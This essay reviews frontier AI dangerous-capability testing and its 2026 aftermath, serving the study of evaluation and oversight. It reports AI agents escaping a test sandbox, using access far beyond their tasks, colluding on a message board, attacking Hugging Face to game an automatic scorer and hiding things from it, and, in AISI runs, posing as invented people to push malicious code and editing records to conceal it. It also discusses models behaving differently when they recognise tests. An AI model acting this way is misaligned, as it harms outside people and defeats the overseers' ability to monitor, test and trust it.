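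As a model works, testers often check whether it mentions, unprompted, that it might be in a test. When Souly and colleagues let the models reason first, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and the pre-release Opus 4.5 in 17.1%. But a model may well recognise a test without mentioning it, so a lower rate is not necessarily progress. In later figures from the same institute, reported in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being under evaluation in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When the testers asked afterwards, however, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

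In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models and found a pattern in each model's activations that separated test questions from real users' messages better than chance, with a best result above 0.7 on the same scale. At least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. The signal may partly reflect subject and style, since benchmark questions differ from ordinary chats in both. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's frequent comments about being tested made the results unreliable.

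Recognising a test threatens the results only if it changes the model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites experiments in which researchers altered models' internal sense of being tested. Safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Li and colleagues note that a model might even behave worse in a test if it detects that it is in a simulation where its actions have no consequences.

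Stein-Perlman, an early admirer of the 2023 paper, later judged that it had aged well with one big exception. Stein-Perlman thinks that alignment evaluations can't provide much evidence against catastrophic misalignment, and that once dangerous capabilities appear, developers should assume their models are misaligned and rely on "control", meaning safeguards that should hold even if a model works against them. Stein-Perlman keeps the pessimistic assumption in the rule of thumb but doesn't think alignment tests can overturn it yet.

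Shevlane and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They gave deceptive alignment as a reason not to rely solely on behavioural tests, and wrote that researchers would ultimately need evaluations able to rule out deliberate attempts by a model to appear safe. But they hoped for a way to conclude with high confidence that even a very capable model is not dangerously misaligned. That hope depended largely on studying models' internals, which was at an early stage. Hubinger shared the hope, but listed the key assumption behind such tests as "???", leaving it unspecified.

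The evidence from 2026 favours Stein-Perlman's view that alignment tests can't establish that a model is safe, though they can still reveal dangerous behaviour. If Souly and colleagues had caught a model sabotaging safety research, that would have been a strong reason not to deploy it. Finding no sabotage was much weaker evidence that a model was safe.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 several OpenAI models showed both dangerous ability and unintended behaviour while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it had reduced the models' refusals and left off safeguards it uses in its public products so that it could measure their maximum ability. The models got out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.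 A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research identified 1,200 agents that were working on separate tasks but had exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. It peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not find evidence that its models were responsible until 20 July. The agents obtained limited private data, so the harm was far from extreme by the 2023 definition.

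OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to get the test's solutions. The outside investigators found that the agents already had a way to manufacture answers, and that their most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how to trick the automatic scorer into accepting those answers. The agents had read that the scorer would check how they got each answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's own version of the scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

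This incident doesn't fit neatly into the table of ability and intent. It was not misuse, because there was no malicious user. But OpenAI had supplied the goal of passing the test, and the models went to extremes to reach it. The company initially treated the incident mainly as a security issue. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". That is misalignment in the 2023 paper's sense, because neither the developer nor any user intended the behaviour. But it doesn't closely match the classic picture of a scheming machine. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. When they tried to conceal something, it was mostly from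 the scorer.

The list of behaviours for alignment tests covers only part of the case. The agents colluded, and they gathered access well beyond what their tasks required, which resembles power-seeking. But OpenAI also attributes the incident to cheating and to persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, and neither is on the list. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Testers who looked only for long-term goals and resistance to shutdown could have missed the problem.

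The incident also shows that recognising a test can distort the result by making a model behave worse, not only by prompting it to behave well for the evaluator. In their written reasoning, these agents identified the test and thought at length about its scorer, and this made their behaviour much worse.

Afterwards OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. A propensity score therefore describes a model in a particular setting. The lower rate is reassuring for ChatGPT's customers, but less so for anyone assessing what the model would do if someone stole its weights and ran it without those protections.

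There were warnings, which bear on whether testing works "in time". An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant these signs were. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running on these tests. The behaviour was detectable, which supports the third premise, but OpenAI had not applied its monitors to a test of some of its most capable models.

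"Model evaluation for extreme risks" warns that a poorly managed test for self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. Its rule of thumb sets conditions for deploying a capable model, but the model in such a test was never meant for deployment. Developers should make the rule's pessimistic assumption, that the model may be misaligned, before a capability test begins. To find out the most a model can do, testers remove its refusals and give it time and tools, so they need containment that would hold even if the model were misaligned.

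## What the paper asked of developers and governments, and what followed

The fourth premise is that companies and governments can base their decisions on test results. Shevlane and colleagues applied it in a workflow that starts before a model exists and continues after its release.

### The workflow

Before a large training run, the developer tests its existing models, including small experimental ones, and uses the results to forecast what the planned model will be able to do. It keeps testing at regular intervals during the run.

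The developer's own staff know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Shevlane et al. suggest that companies could put some of these staff in a unit that is separate from the people building the model and reports directly to the company's leaders. Outside researchers also get access, probably through an online interface, and can look for whatever they think matters. Independent auditors test the model to help judge whether it is safe to release, or whether a new one is safe to train.

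All these results feed into risk assessments, which guide four kinds of decision:

- **Training.** If results are worrying enough, the developer delays or pauses the run. It can study why the problem arose, change the training method or train a smaller model. Any change should fix the cause, because one that only improves the test score leaves the danger in place. Eventually, an auditor or regulator might have to approve risky runs.
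- **Deployment.** The developer releases the model gradually as evidence of its safety builds up. It can limit the number of users, the tools the model can use and how long it acts without supervision. A model that is good at finding software flaws might go first to a few hundred vetted security engineers, for example. Testing continues after release, because users discover new abilities and developers update their models.
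- **Disclosure.** Developers report worrying results to one another and to regulators, share their risk assessments before release, publish scientific findings and show policymakers what the models can do.
- **Security.** The developer protects the model against outsiders and its own staff, and protects everyone else against the model. Measures include isolating the model, monitoring it and requiring two people to authorise changes to the systems that run it.

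Shevlane and colleagues ask developers to invest in research on testing models for extreme risks, write internal policies for responding to the results, give outside researchers access to their models, and educate policymakers. They suggest that policymakers track dangerous capabilities and invest in outside evaluation. The only recommendations that would bind companies are that policymakers require external audits of highly capable models and write the tests into regulation, so that models posing extreme risks are not deployed.

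### What developers did

The paper's influence is easiest to see in research. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and self-reasoning. These areas closely match the 2023 paper's list, and Shevlane and several of his co-authors on that paper took part in the work. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. These results gave the company little reason to withhold a model, so they don't show whether it would do so after more serious ones.

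Google DeepMind published its policy for more serious evaluation results, the Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. The first version set "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The company has since revised it three times, most recently as version 3.1 in April 2026. That version adds lower "tracked" levels, which trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Shevlane et al. similarly wanted tests with a wide range of difficulty so that developers could see a danger approaching.

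Other companies' policies resemble the paper's proposal, but it is less clear that the paper caused them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with such policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Staff of OpenAI and Anthropic co-wrote the 2023 paper, and their companies were already having models tested. The paper may therefore have described an agreement that was already forming, as well as helping to form it.

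The best-documented case of test results slowing work on a model came in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

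Further tests confirmed the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, then planned to limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company's policy had committed it to pausing development at this threshold, and that it had never before paused parts of AI development over safety concerns.

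That summer's delays had other causes besides test results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the wider slowdown, including a two-week pause in some training, to the Astra results and the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks after its agents took unauthorised actions during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

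Astra is still good evidence for the fourth premise. OpenAI set a threshold in advance, its tests suggested that a model had reached it, and the company accepted a costly delay. But OpenAI also interpreted the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement. The case shows that a company can restrain itself, but it doesn't show that anyone else could have restrained OpenAI if it had decided differently.

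### What governments did

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the closest match to the paper's call for governments to track dangerous capabilities. Jade Leung, who co-wrote the paper, had been appointed its chief technology officer by May 2024. An early UK government description of the institute's work includes testing whether AI systems can replicate autonomously, deceive humans and create more powerful AI models, all of which are on the 2023 list. The institute has now tested more than 30 models. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release.

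AISI can't order a company to change a model, and in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) it says it is not seeking to mandate requirements. American testing is voluntary too. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the government's testing centre, CAISI, expanded its work with companies in May 2026. An executive order the next month called for a framework under which companies could choose to give the government access to models up to 30 days before wider release. The limit was reportedly 90 days in an earlier draft. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials also directed CAISI to stop publishing its reports. Unpublished test results can still inform officials, but they contribute much less to the public disclosure that Shevlane and colleagues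 wanted.

The EU has gone further, with binding rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, and it gives the European Commission power to restrict or recall a model. A company that doesn't sign the voluntary Code of Practice still has to comply with the Act. Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions, and about 20 business days for most tests. Shevlane et al. also suggested a minimum period for testing before release. Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper, helped lead the groups that drafted the Code, so the paper probably had some influence on it, though many other people worked on the Code.

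California's SB 53 is also binding. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in assessing their models. It does not require an audit or let the state block a release. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere.

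The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, comes closer to the paper's last recommendation. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, but Congress has not passed it.

### Whether companies act on outside findings

Most outside testers can only publish a finding and hope that the developer responds. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined how often developers do. Casper, Singh and colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations. Of the findings in these reports, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public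 response from the developer.

The study counted a response only if it was a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. It would count a company that quietly fixed a problem as having done nothing. The true rate of inaction is probably lower than 86%, perhaps much lower, because companies have good reasons not to publicize how someone got past their safeguards, but outsiders can't verify undisclosed fixes. The study also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of a broader set of 211 adverse findings, with binding action in only one case.

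Together with Astra, these figures suggest that companies respond more reliably to their own tests than to outside tests, probably because they choose their own tests and thresholds. This makes outside testing, which is meant to check the developer, the weakest part of the workflow.

### The limits of acting on results

A company that acted on every test result would still make bad decisions if its tests missed the danger. Shevlane and colleagues acknowledge five limits of testing besides hidden abilities and deceptive alignment.

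Some risks depend on factors outside the model. For example, a model might become dangerous when someone connects it to a tool released a year later. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger version of this argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). If someone asks a model for a persuasive email to a company's customers, the email might be honest marketing or part of a fraud, and the harmful part may be a link that the model never processes. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences should mainly be outside the model, as email filters are.

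This is a good objection to calling a model "safe" because it passed a test, but a weaker one to testing for danger. A model that can break into hardened browsers by itself is worrying in many settings, even though defenders can use the same skill to repair the browsers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to give early warning of what attackers could do. Under the 2023 workflow, developers can also change the setting, as OpenAI did when it limited access to Astra's cyber abilities. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a compatible view, treating capability tests as only a first step in judging risk.

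Unknown threats are harder to deal with because nobody can write a test for a threat they haven't imagined. Open-ended testing can help by revealing behavior that testers didn't expect, but it also carries risks.

Abilities can also emerge suddenly as models grow, which undermines forecasts based on smaller ones. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluations can reliably forecast future abilities. The Astra case partly supports their view. OpenAI had first treated a model as "High" for cybersecurity in February 2026, so it knew that its models' abilities in this area were increasing. But it reached its conclusion about Astra only after the model existed, following a few days of striking results. The tests could therefore affect Astra's release, but not the decision to start training it.

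Too few evaluators have enough access, too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) observes that companies largely control what evaluators assess, who does it, who pays and what the public learns. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks that these evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. Those conditions address independence but don't oblige a company to act.

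The last limit is **overtrust**. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because of a test that gave models a chance to attack surrounding infrastructure instead of doing their assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked the infrastructure in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Four weeks later, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that others rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. The two tests measured different things, so both results can be right, but someone who had seen only the first would have been far too confident in Astra's alignment.

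Mukobi raises a more basic doubt in *Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (2024), arguing that evaluations may add little to what people learn from real-world use, and that better understanding may not lead to better decisions. The first argument is unpersuasive for extreme risks, because learning from real-world use could mean waiting for a catastrophe. The second is stronger, given the Belfer figures. Shevlane and colleagues would presumably reply that this is why they asked for mandatory audits and regulation, most of which governments have not yet introduced.

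### Four ways that testing can do harm

Testing can spread dangerous knowledge. Shevlane et al. worry about revealing test questions, results and elicitation techniques, the last of which could help a criminal draw the same abilities out of a similar model. They liken some work on deliberately training dangerous models to "gain-of-function" research in virology, where scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to study it. Even a short public statement can be informative. They give the example of the atomic bomb in the 1940s, when simply knowing that such a weapon could work may have been more useful to a rival than any technical detail.

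Sharing results can also increase competitive pressure, because a rival that learns of a strong new model may rush out its own and spend less time on safety. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers tell one another promptly about important alignment problems, but report dangerous capabilities only when a model passes certain high thresholds. OpenAI's first announcement about Astra was close to this, since it named the threshold but gave no scores, though it still revealed to every competitor that a much stronger model was coming.

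Another hazard is **superficial improvement**. Shevlane et al. compare it to the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company fitted cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A developer could cheat in a similar way by training a model on the test, and this could also happen by accident if the questions leaked into the training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about such contamination, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra still clearly beat its predecessor. Even with private tests, which are a good defence against leaks, developers who keep discarding the models that fail may gradually select for training methods that produce models good at appearing safe.

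Finally, a test can harm people while it is running. In the 2023 example, a TaskRabbit worker received deceptive messages. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a much more serious case.

The institute had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to see the most the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

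In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, then posed as several invented people to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity so that it looked harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that harm had been only narrowly avoided in several cases.

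AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July, and the institute stopped the runs within about an hour. But the behaviour had begun three days earlier, and nobody had been monitoring the agents in real time. The behaviour was partly explained by prompts that had wrongly led some agents to believe they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope, but others misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. The institute could not say with certainty when the agent understood that its actions were real.

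Accidents of this kind seem to be rare but not confined to one institute. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This low rate is only limited reassurance, because a single run can reach thousands of computers.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. On 1 October 2026, it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* that it had tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and that it could resume most of its testing. The tighter controls make the tests less realistic, because the agent stands in for a human attacker, who can use the internet freely. AISI is trying to keep as much realism as it can, but its testers now have to justify giving a model internet access instead of granting it by default.
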